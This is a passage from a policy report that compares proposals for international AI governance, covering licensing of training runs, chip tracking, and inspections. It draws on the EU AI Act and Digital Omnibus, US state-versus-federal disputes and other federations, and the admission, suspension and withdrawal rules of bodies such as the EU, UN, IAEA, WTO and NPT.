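The company applies to Christoph's international organisation, whose Scientific Advisory Board and Ethics and Equity Commission must both approve the proposal. The data centre needs a licence, and the organisation tracks the chips in real time and sends inspectors. Before release, the model must pass a series of tests. In one, it must keep to ethical constraints in more than 99.99 per cent of 10,000 scenarios, which allows no failures. It then spends at least three months under observation. If the company cheats, the organisation fines it and cuts off its computing. The company can appeal to an independent panel. Canada's own regulator makes none of these decisions,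 though Canadian courts would presumably have to handle any prosecution.

Under the **draft treaty against superintelligence**, Canada must forbid the run because it is 300 times over the limit. The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but a general-purpose frontier model would be unlikely to qualify. If the company cuts its plan to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original, Canada reports the run to the technical body and gives it access to the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run. The technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. If the company trains the larger model in secret and Canada does nothing, the Council can demand Canada's chips or call for sanctions. Any other member could ultimately attack the data centre if it had credible evidence of an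 attempt to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the limit is such an attempt.

### Who would hold each power

| Power | Stauffacher | Belfield | Christoph | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Treaty for extreme risks; countries for the rest | Agency, building on national rules | Central organisation | Technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes |
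| Licensing | Nobody named | National regulators | Central organisation | US and Chinese inspectors for medium runs; larger runs banned |
| Tracking chips | Nobody named | Chip-producing countries and companies | Central organisation | Technical body and member states |
| Inspecting | Nobody named | National regulators, later also the agency | Central organisation | Technical body, United States and China |
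| Joint research | Regional computing centres | US-led allied partnership | International AGI programme | None at first |
| Sharing benefits | Development banks and governments | Agency | Central organisation | Members may keep using monitored chips |
| Punishing breaches | Nobody named | National regulators for firms; chip exporters for countries | Central organisation, with UN support | Council recommends; member states act |

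### Which powers need a centre?

For AI, the subsidiarity test turns largely on whether one country's lapse would harm the others.

The case for global authority is strongest for tracking chips. A country that allowed large untracked clusters could undo everyone else's limits, and Belfield compares such a "compute haven" to a tax haven. One way to find a missing chip is to send it a coded message and time the reply. If the reply takes too long, the chip is probably not where its owner claims. Tracking needs common rules but not universal membership. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

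Outsiders need to carry out inspections because rival countries do not believe each other's reports. Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips. A shared inspectorate could ease that suspicion if its members let it visit the sites that worry their rivals.

Central licensing is harder to justify. A national regulator can judge a training run as well as an international regulator can if both apply the same standard and somebody checks the results. The main danger is that a government will be lenient with a company it sees as a national champion. Foreign inspectors would reduce that danger, but a rival government could then refuse permission simply to hold back a competitor.

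The global body would set standards for dangerous training runs, because a weak rule in one country puts every country at risk. Countries would keep the power to regulate matters such as the use of AI in hiring, where a weak rule mostly affects the country that made it. National courts could fine companies that break the rules, but the global body would penalize governments, since governments cannot be relied on to punish themselves.

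Joint research and benefit-sharing mostly fail the test for central control. If a country stays out of a shared laboratory, the others lose its contribution but are no less safe. The laboratory needs central control only if it is meant to replace all others, because a rival project would then restart the race. Sharing benefits has a political purpose, since countries that gain nothing from the system may refuse to follow its rules.

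People can apply the same test and reach very different answers. Scher and colleagues write that their draft centralises "only those few functions which must be centralized", which is close to a statement of subsidiarity. But they believe a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so those functions include deciding what AI research is allowed. Someone who expects smaller disasters could apply the same principle and support only Stauffacher's narrow treaty.

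The boundary would also move as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years, which is less than the smallest run that Scher and colleagues would monitor. To keep covering the same dangerous abilities, the threshold would have to fall, which would bring ever smaller computers under central control. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. His approach spares small developers, but the global body would gradually stop supervising models with abilities that once required central supervision.

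### One central body or several?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single AI organisation with a scattered set of institutions. A single organisation would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It would also suit small countries, which cannot send experts to a dozen forums. Stauffacher cites a UN finding from 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the major international AI initiatives. Some of those initiatives, such as the G7's, were never open to these countries, so cost does not fully explain their absence.

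Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central body could be slow. Christoph expects his organisation to need five to seven years to become fully operational, while companies train a frontier model in months. The draft treaty against superintelligence would partly address this by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could deal with urgent risks first, though they concede that this may make it harder to enlist other countries later.

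A central body could also fail easily. Under the draft treaty, a serious dispute between the United States and China would block every new Council decision. Most of these designs also depend on frontier training staying in large, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training across many sites, made such data centres unnecessary. Several institutions with different methods would be less likely to all fail at once.

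Another difficulty is that rules strict enough to achieve much also keep countries from joining. Belfield and Scher et al. both try to solve this by reserving advanced chips for countries that follow the rules. That should work on countries that depend on imported chips. It gives much less leverage over the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, and its effect on China will shrink if Chinese manufacturers catch up.

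In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Klein and Patrick expect a set of overlapping institutions instead of a single one. Stauffacher's design would follow this pattern, with the UN hosting the negotiations and reviewing the threshold, while the OECD, the UN's telecommunications agency and a network of national AI safety institutes handle technical cooperation. One practical advantage is that work on common tests can start before anyone signs a treaty.

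The drawback is forum shopping, in which governments choose whichever forum has the weakest rules. This may do little harm for testing methods, since competing methods can improve one another. But it could defeat a limit on dangerous training, because a developer would need only one lenient authority. It is probably better to have a single authority for training limits and chips, and several institutions for everything else. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also thought a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues, but warned that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

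### Could a strong centre abuse its power?

A body strong enough to restrain the leading AI companies could itself become dangerous. The Future of Life Institute asked applicants for its grants how a single AGI project could avoid corruption, authoritarian control and capture by special interests. It quoted its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who argues that whoever operated a perfectly loyal AGI would quickly gain far too much power. Other governments would see this as a threat to their existence and might try to destroy the system.

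This objection applies most strongly to Christoph's design, because one organisation would ban other AGI projects, run its own and distribute the benefits. He proposes term limits, auditors who rotate every two years, a tribunal of nine judges and a cap on the voting power of any bloc. These safeguards might restrain an ordinary agency, but they would be much weaker against officials who controlled the world's only AGI, because the tribunal would have no comparable power to enforce its rulings.

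In Belfield's finished plan, the agency sets and checks standards while the allied partnership trains the models. This separation reduces the danger, although many of the same governments would belong to both. He also describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every participating government had approved it with a digital signature. No government could then misuse the shared data centre alone, but any of them could block its work.

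Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones on legitimacy and resistance to misuse, and below both on feasibility. The ranking is his judgement, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree. Countries outside the alliance might see little difference between a project the United States owned and one it only led.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous than a treaty. They expect that, without one, between one and ten people would control a superintelligence, whereas their draft would stop anyone from having one. This is a good answer to the fear that the centre would own a superintelligence, but it does less to address abuse of the monitoring system. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, including other members' chip registers and details of their training runs. Governments would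 also keep track of AI researchers, and a repressive one could use that information against its critics. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of the system could serve authoritarian ends, and they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. Most members could not insist on these safeguards, because the Council could rewrite the treaty without those members.

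## How do the European Union and existing federations divide authority over AI?

Nobody has tried any of these designs globally. But the European Union and several federations already divide authority over AI between a centre and its members, and they have run into some of the problems a global body would face.

### The split in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies in all 27 member states directly. It also covers foreign companies that put AI on the EU market (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

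The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. It leaves most AI products to national governments. In each country, a market surveillance authority investigates AI products on sale, and a notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test certain high-risk products before they reach the market.

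*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) describes two further bodies that connect the levels. The AI Board has one representative from each country and advises on how to apply the Act consistently. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, with at least one from every member state, can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

The EU's division of authority over AI broadly follows the principle of subsidiarity, since 27 national investigations of a model sold across the EU would mostly repeat each other.

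### National governments were late

Each country had to name both kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. According to Pinto, only Denmark and Lithuania had legally done so on time. A week before the deadline, 21 governments had not sent their parliaments a bill, and 13 had not announced which authorities they would choose. Pinto used public documents, so the count may omit decisions governments made in private.

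Countries missed the deadline for ordinary reasons. French officials reportedly spent months arguing over which agencies would get which powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill, and Germany had held an early election. In June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both authorities, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had designated none. Germany's bill still had to pass both houses of parliament.

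The AI Act binds companies directly, as Hamilton's argument for binding people instead of governments would recommend, but it relies on national governments to enforce many of its rules. Until these delays end, a company in a country with no enforcement authority still has legal duties, though perhaps nobody there has the power to investigate it. A global body could face the same problem even if its charter applied to companies.

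The Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to the Court of Justice, a remedy that Congress lacked in the 1780s, but most governments still missed the deadline.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, delays in setting up national authorities and writing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU responded by postponing some rules and giving the AI Office more to do.

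The postponed rules cover high-risk AI, much of which national authorities supervise. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for the regulated products.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been the sole supervisor of many products built on general-purpose models. It supervises a hiring tool that Google builds on its own Gemini model, for example, while the German authority supervises a similar tool that a German start-up builds on Gemini. Employers who use either tool answer to their national authorities.

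| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Products that a company builds on its own model, or on one from the same corporate group | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Products built on another company's model | National authorities |
| AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and some financial services | Mostly national authorities |
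| Organisations that use another company's AI | National authorities |

Without the rule about corporate groups, a company could choose a national regulator for its chatbot by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

For the products it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and enter business premises anywhere in the EU. Its inspectors may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also make a company's promises legally binding, or order the company to fix a product or withdraw it from sale.

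The Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, such as using AI to manipulate people into harming themselves. The limit is 3 per cent for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models. The limits are instead €35 million and €15 million where those amounts are higher, except for smaller firms. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the limits are €3 billion for an ordinary breach and about €14 million a day for refusing to cooperate.

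The AI Office has no police of its own. If a company blocks an inspection, the national authority must help the Office and, where appropriate, call in the police. Where national law requires a warrant, a national judge checks that the planned search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Fines go into the EU's budget.

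National authorities keep some influence over cases they no longer handle. If one suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision is breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, explaining what it plans to do or why it will not act.

The AI Office has held these powers for only a few months, so it has little track record of using them. The Omnibus also calls for more permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the number to the EU's normal budget process.

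### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so the states have acted first. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a transparency and accountability measure for the largest models.

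Many companies and federal politicians want a single national standard in place of these laws. Congress could set one through preemption, by which a valid federal law displaces state law on the same subject, but it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a policy statement suggesting that existing federal rules override laws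 like Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to displace state law. EPIC's argument about the president is strong, because an executive order is not an act of Congress. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with powers Congress has given them.

Federal pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado's 2024 act regulated the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a version that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

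*Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court bars Congress from compelling states to pass or enforce a federal programme, so the US federal government can't order them to carry out its AI policy. The EU, however, can require its members to create authorities and enforce EU law. The US federal government has stronger police and courts than the EU, but the EU has more power in this respect over its members' governments.

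### A federal floor or a federal ceiling?

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main requirements as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by independent organisations. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

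A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules, while a floor stops them only from setting weaker ones. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. A ceiling would prevent New York from requiring reports within 72 hours, but a floor would allow it, and a company operating nationwide would then have to meet the shorter deadline.

Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. States could not place new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

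By mid-September, committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Later that month Trahan called for minimum federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in place. The Democrats could pass a bill setting such standards, but Trump could veto it.

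At the end of November 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state laws on frontier AI, and Broadband Breakfast still considered a court ruling in the administration's favour possible. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think the election result could lead to a federal standard.

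Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which law is stricter. One state might demand faster incident reports than federal law but require no outside audits. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws rule by rule or as a whole.

### What other federations report

The Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government, held a workshop in May 2026 with 17 experts from nine countries. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) reports four common themes: unequal capacity, poor coordination, a gap between plans and practice, and political conflict.

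Capacity varies widely within a single federation. Goiás was the first Brazilian state to pass its own AI laws and set up formal AI education, while some other states have barely started. Some national strategies, such as Brazil's and Pakistan's, depend on regional and local governments that may lack the money or expertise to carry them out. Those governments may also disagree with the strategy, and they need not follow it in areas where they have exclusive authority.

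Germany's experience shows how hard it is to fix fragmentation by adding a forum. The federal and state governments created a permanent conference of digital ministers because their earlier digital projects had been fragmented. The conference can't make binding decisions, so it depends on ministers keeping their promises. Whittington and colleagues consider its effectiveness unproven.

Dividing authority also has benefits, since regional governments can adapt national policy to local needs, learn from each other and share expertise. Canada's highly independent provinces rely on overlapping agreements to align their rules and share data. The workshop did not measure whether such arrangements produce better results than central control.

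The Forum's findings are the impressions of a small group, and they deal more with how governments adopt AI than with how they restrain dangerous models. But they fit the EU's experience: many governments named their authorities late, and the EU then postponed some of the rules. A global body would have an even wider range of members. If German officials needed more than a year to set up an AI authority, a poor country with few AI specialists would probably need longer, or a lot of help.

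### Is authority fragmenting in the United States and China?

Wu argues that the United States and China are moving towards similarly fragmented AI regulation from opposite directions. American states regulate AI while the federal government plays a limited part. China's central government keeps overall control but lets local governments interpret national policies and try out new ones, then decides which of these to spread.

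Wu attributes the convergence to the growing role of technology companies, which act as regulators alongside central and local governments. They build the systems, set many of the technical standards and know more than the officials who oversee them. They can also play one jurisdiction off against another. Wu calls the result "techno-federalism". Unlike an ordinary federation, it has no constitutional plan, and it is unclear who is responsible for what.

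The comparison is useful but applies the word "federalism" loosely. An American state can keep its AI law when the president objects, as the past year has shown, whereas China's central government can take back the discretion it has granted to a city. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese arrangement is decentralisation within a single state, not a federation.

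Fragmentation also varies by subject. In Wu's chart of American law, export controls on chips are federal, while the zoning of data centres is a state matter. Control over chips, the power a global body has the best case for holding, is therefore already fairly centralised in the United States. An international limit on data centres would reach further into matters that states and cities now decide.

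Wu's argument still matters for anyone negotiating with the United States and China. A promise from Washington does not by itself change California's law, and a Chinese local government that wants investment may not apply Beijing's orders as written. A global body would need to check what companies do in each place as well as what national law requires.

### What could a global body copy?

The EU's basic split is the easiest part to copy. A global body could supervise the few companies that make frontier models and leave the many uses of AI to its members. It could also borrow the EU's rule on corporate groups, and the right of a national regulator to ask the centre to act and get a reasoned answer within four months.

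Floor preemption would also suit a global body. Countries with strict laws could join without weakening them, so they would have one less reason to refuse. Companies would gain less, since they would still face different rules in different countries. The charter would have to name a court or panel to decide which rules count as stricter.

The EU's delays suggest a further provision that the EU did not adopt. If a country missed the deadline for naming a regulator, the global body could supervise its companies until it named one. Governments might resent this, but their resentment would give them a reason to meet the deadline. The provision would work only where the government let foreign officials in.

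Most of the AI Office's power would be much harder to reproduce. Its inspectors can enter a building because national police must help them and national judges accept the Court of Justice as the final authority. Its fines are credible because the companies have offices, bank accounts and customers in countries that will enforce the fines. A global body would have none of this support unless its members passed laws to provide it, and a government could refuse to help when inspectors tried to inspect its own leading company.

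Money is another difference. The American executive order threatens states with the loss of federal grants, a threat that requires a large budget. A global body funded by its members would have little to withhold unless it controlled something they wanted, such as advanced chips or access to a shared laboratory.

The EU's shared lawmaking may be its hardest advantage to copy. The EU rewrote parts of the AI Act less than two years after it took effect. The changes bound every member state because the EU treaties let its institutions pass such laws without each government's consent. Most treaties bind a country to an amendment only if it agrees. A global body with that rule could end up enforcing an outdated limit on countries that had not yet ratified the new one.

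## How would countries join, and could they leave or be expelled?

The EU's members accepted its lawmaking rules when they joined. A global AI body would also depend on what countries promise when joining, and on whether it could hold them to those promises.

### How the United States admits states

Article IV of the US Constitution lets Congress admit a new state by passing an ordinary law. If the new state takes land from an existing one, that state's legislature must also agree, as Virginia's did for Kentucky. According to the GPO (2022) commentary, thirty-seven states have joined under this rule, from Vermont in 1791 to Hawaii in 1959. An early draft required two-thirds of Congress to approve each new state, but the delegates to the Constitutional Convention removed that requirement.

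The usual route to US statehood comes from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which is older than the Constitution. It set out three stages for the land north-west of the Ohio River. At first, Congress appointed a governor and judges. Once a district had 5,000 free adult men, it could elect an assembly and send a delegate to Congress who could speak but not vote. With 60,000 free inhabitants, it could become a state if its constitution was republican and followed the Ordinance's principles, which included a ban on slavery. Congress could also admit a district with fewer people.

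For many later states, Congress passed an enabling act, which told a territory's people how to write a constitution and what to put in it. The Heritage Foundation's *Admissions Clause* mentions bans on bigamy in the acts for Utah, Arizona, New Mexico and Oklahoma. A territory that meets every condition still has no right to join. Puerto Rico has more than fifty times the population the Northwest Ordinance required, and its voters backed statehood in 2020 and 2024, but Congress has not admitted it.

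Congress has much less control over a state once it has joined. The enabling act for Oklahoma required the state to keep its capital at Guthrie until 1913, and Oklahoma accepted this by an "ordinance irrevocable". In December 1910, three years after joining, its legislature moved the capital to Oklahoma City anyway. Property owners in Guthrie sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), holding that new states join on an equal footing with the original ones. Congress could not have dictated the location of the capital in an original state such as Georgia, so it could not do so in Oklahoma, even with Oklahoma's consent.

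Congress may still withhold admission until it approves a state's constitution, but the state can amend that constitution afterwards. President Taft objected to a clause in Arizona's constitution that let voters remove judges, so Arizona deleted it, became a state in February 1912 and restored the clause that November. After admission, an entry condition binds the state only if Congress could impose the same rule on every state, as it can with rules on interstate commerce.

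A global AI body might admit a country on condition that it licenses large training runs. If the charter requires licensing from all members, the country remains bound after it joins. But if the body demanded something from that country alone, such as extra inspections because of a past secret project, an equal-footing rule would cancel the demand when the country joined. The founders would have to choose between equal status for all members and special terms for those they trust least.

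### How the European Union admits countries

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, any European state that respects the EU's values may apply to join. The member governments must agree unanimously, and a majority of all members of the European Parliament must consent. Every member state must then ratify an accession treaty.

The main conditions for joining the EU are the Copenhagen criteria, which EU leaders adopted in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The European Commission checks the candidate's laws and institutions in 35 policy areas, called chapters, and all member governments must agree before the candidate can open or close a chapter.

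Joining the European Union takes years. Croatia, the newest member, applied in 2003 and joined in 2013. Because all members must agree to admit a country, one government can also hold up a candidate for its own reasons. North Macedonia applied in 2004, but Greece blocked it in a dispute over the country's name. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019, and the next year Bulgaria blocked it over history and language.

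The Copenhagen criteria are closer than the American rules to what an AI body would need, because the Commission examines both whether a candidate country has adopted EU law and whether it can apply it. But the examination covers only the law at the time of entry. Most EU governments missed the deadline for naming their authorities under the AI Act, which was passed years after they joined.

### Entry to the UN, the IAEA and the World Trade Organization

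Global organisations generally require less of applicants. The UN admits "peace-loving" states that it judges able and willing to carry out their duties, though any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an admission, as the United States did with Palestine's in April 2024.

The IAEA's Statute uses a similar test of ability and willingness but gives nobody a veto. UN members could avoid the test by signing the Statute within 90 days and then ratifying it. To keep the agency from starting without key countries, its founders required eighteen states to ratify the Statute before it took effect, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI charter could copy this rule and name the countries with the most advanced chips and models.

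The World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiates separate terms with each applicant. China's talks took fifteen years, counting those with the WTO's predecessor, and ended in 2001 with obligations that older members did not have, including annual reviews of its compliance for eight years. The United States could not impose such terms on a new state in matters of state power, but the extra terms reassured WTO members that doubted China's promises.

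| Body | Who may apply | Who decides | Majority | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually a US territory | Congress, and any state that would lose land | Simple majority in each house | Congress sets them each time |
| European Union | European states | Member governments and European Parliament | Unanimous governments; majority of all MEPs; ratification by every member | EU values and Copenhagen criteria |
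| United Nations | Any peace-loving state | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Nine of fifteen in the Council with no veto; two-thirds in the Assembly | Able and willing to carry out the Charter |
| IAEA | Any state | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Simple majority in both | Able and willing to carry out the Statute |
| WTO | States and customs territories that control their own trade policy | Ministerial Conference | Two-thirds of members on paper; consensus in practice | Terms negotiated with each applicant |

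### Where the AI proposals fall

The AI proposals range from open membership to small clubs. A UN framework convention like the one the World Federalist Movement wants would normally be open to every state on the same terms. Open membership gives it the best claim to represent the world, but does little to keep out a government that signs and then ignores the rules.

Christoph would also let every country join his organisation, but reserve seats on its executive council for the major AI powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. To attract hesitant governments, he suggests letting them observe first and join later without significant penalties, much as American territories sent non-voting delegates to Congress. They could also opt in to parts of the system, such as access to computing, without ratifying the whole treaty. This option could backfire, because a government that can get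 computing without taking on all the treaty's duties has less reason to ratify it.

A third approach begins with a small group of countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries' systems of AI regulation. They recommend broad talks that include all UN members, but also suggest that a smaller group consider starting at the same time and expanding later. The smaller group might be the only way to get an early agreement. It could also speed up the broader talks, since governments that delayed would risk having to join under rules others had written. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which also started with a limited membership.

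Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also want to make joining easier. A country without its own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its AI companies, and its courts and regulators would still impose any penalties.

Belfield's plan would reserve advanced chips for countries that follow the rules. This is the most direct reward for joining, though it would matter little to a country content to rent computing power from abroad.

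### Why members are harder to influence than applicants

The central weakness of entry conditions is that a country has more reason to comply before it joins than after. An applicant that refuses a condition gets none of the benefits of membership, but a member that stops complying keeps them unless the other members agree to take them away. It may also have gained a vote that it can use to protect itself.

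The EU's experience with Poland and Hungary shows how this happens. Both passed the Copenhagen test and joined in 2004. Governments in both countries later weakened the independence of their courts, which would have counted heavily against a new applicant. The EU's remedy was Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which works in steps:

1. Four-fifths of the other governments, with the European Parliament's consent, can find a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's values.
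2. All the other heads of government, again with Parliament's consent, can find that a serious and persistent breach exists.
3. A qualified majority of governments can then suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote.

The Commission opened the case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened the one against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197. The governments held hearings but never voted on even the first step in either case. The second step looked hopeless because it required every other government to agree, and Poland and Hungary had promised to protect each other.

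Both cases moved toward closure after voters replaced the two governments. The Commission closed Poland's in May 2024, a few months after Donald Tusk's new government presented a plan to restore judicial independence. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán has left office, and the Parliament could end the case in early 2027, according to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026). The centre-right EPP Group argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches EU values. The Socialists want to slow the process, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). Neither country has lost any rights under Article 7.

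Withholding money gave the EU more leverage. In December 2022 the governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funding under a newer regulation that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary then changed some of its laws on the courts, and a year later the Commission released about €10 billion from other funds it had been withholding. The release came the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine. Many members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain in which Hungary had used its veto on Ukraine to escape pressure over its courts.

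An AI body could keep more of its leverage by delivering benefits gradually. For example, it could approve chip sales one year at a time and periodically recertify each country's regulation. It could also stop the benefits automatically when inspectors reported a serious breach, unless members voted to continue them. Two governments protecting each other would then have to win a vote to keep the benefits flowing, whereas under Article 7 they only had to block a vote.

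Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to trade. The IAIO would certify a country only after it had passed a law restricting trade with uncertified countries. If another country later lost its certificate, the restrictions would apply without a new political decision, and anyone who wanted to spare it would have to get the rules changed. This could work well against a medium-sized economy, but governments might quickly change their laws to avoid the cost of restricting trade with the largest ones.

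### Suspension and expulsion

Most of these bodies have no procedure for expelling a member. The UN can expel states that persistently violate its Charter, but it has never done so. In 1974, France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed an attempt to expel South Africa over apartheid.

| Body | Suspending a member | Expelling a member | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No procedure | No procedure | Only by revolution or with the other states' consent |
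| European Union | Article 7 | No procedure | Article 50, normally within two years |
| United Nations | Two-thirds of the Assembly, after Security Council enforcement action and on its recommendation | Two-thirds of the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation | No rule in the Charter |
| IAEA | Two-thirds of the General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | No procedure | Written notice |
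| WTO | No general procedure | No general procedure | Six months' notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No procedure | No procedure | Three months' notice |

Expulsion would often be a poor punishment for an AI body to impose, because it would free a country from its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors, just when the other members had most reason to worry about it. The IAEA's Statute avoids this by letting the General Conference suspend a persistent violator's "privileges and rights" while the country remains a member with obligations. An AI charter could similarly suspend a country's votes and chip imports but continue inspections. The country might respond by leaving, so the exit rules matter as well.

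### Three ways to handle a departure

The American rule is the strictest. In February 1861, Texans voted by about three to one to leave the Union. During the Civil War, the state's Confederate government sold US government bonds to two men, White and Chiles, and after the war Texas sued to recover them. Chiles argued that Texas had rebelled and could no longer sue as a state. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas had never left, because its union with the other states was permanent "except through revolution or through consent of the States". By then the Union army had already ended the secession by force. A global AI body would have no such army, and many governments would refuse to join an organisation they could never leave.

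Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union allows a member to leave for any reason. The departing member notifies the others and negotiates the terms. If there is no agreement after two years, its membership ends unless every government accepts an extension. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. The delay gave both sides time to settle citizens' rights, the Irish border and money, and the UK agreed to pay its share of commitments the EU had made while it was a member.

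The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in March 1993 that it would leave, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had found signs of undeclared plutonium and asked to inspect two more sites. It suspended the decision a day before the three months ran out.

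North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but it still had to accept inspections because that duty came from a separate agreement under the NPT. In January 2003 it revived an earlier notice of withdrawal from the NPT and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council's sanctions since then have not made it disarm.

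A three-month notice period would be even less useful for AI. The training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier would take 100 days, so a government could give notice on the day a company began and be free of the treaty before the company finished. A notice period of a year or more, with inspections until the last day, would prevent this and give the remaining members time to prepare. But a government determined to cheat could still shut the inspectors out, as North Korea did in December 2002.

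### What could the body do about chips and models?

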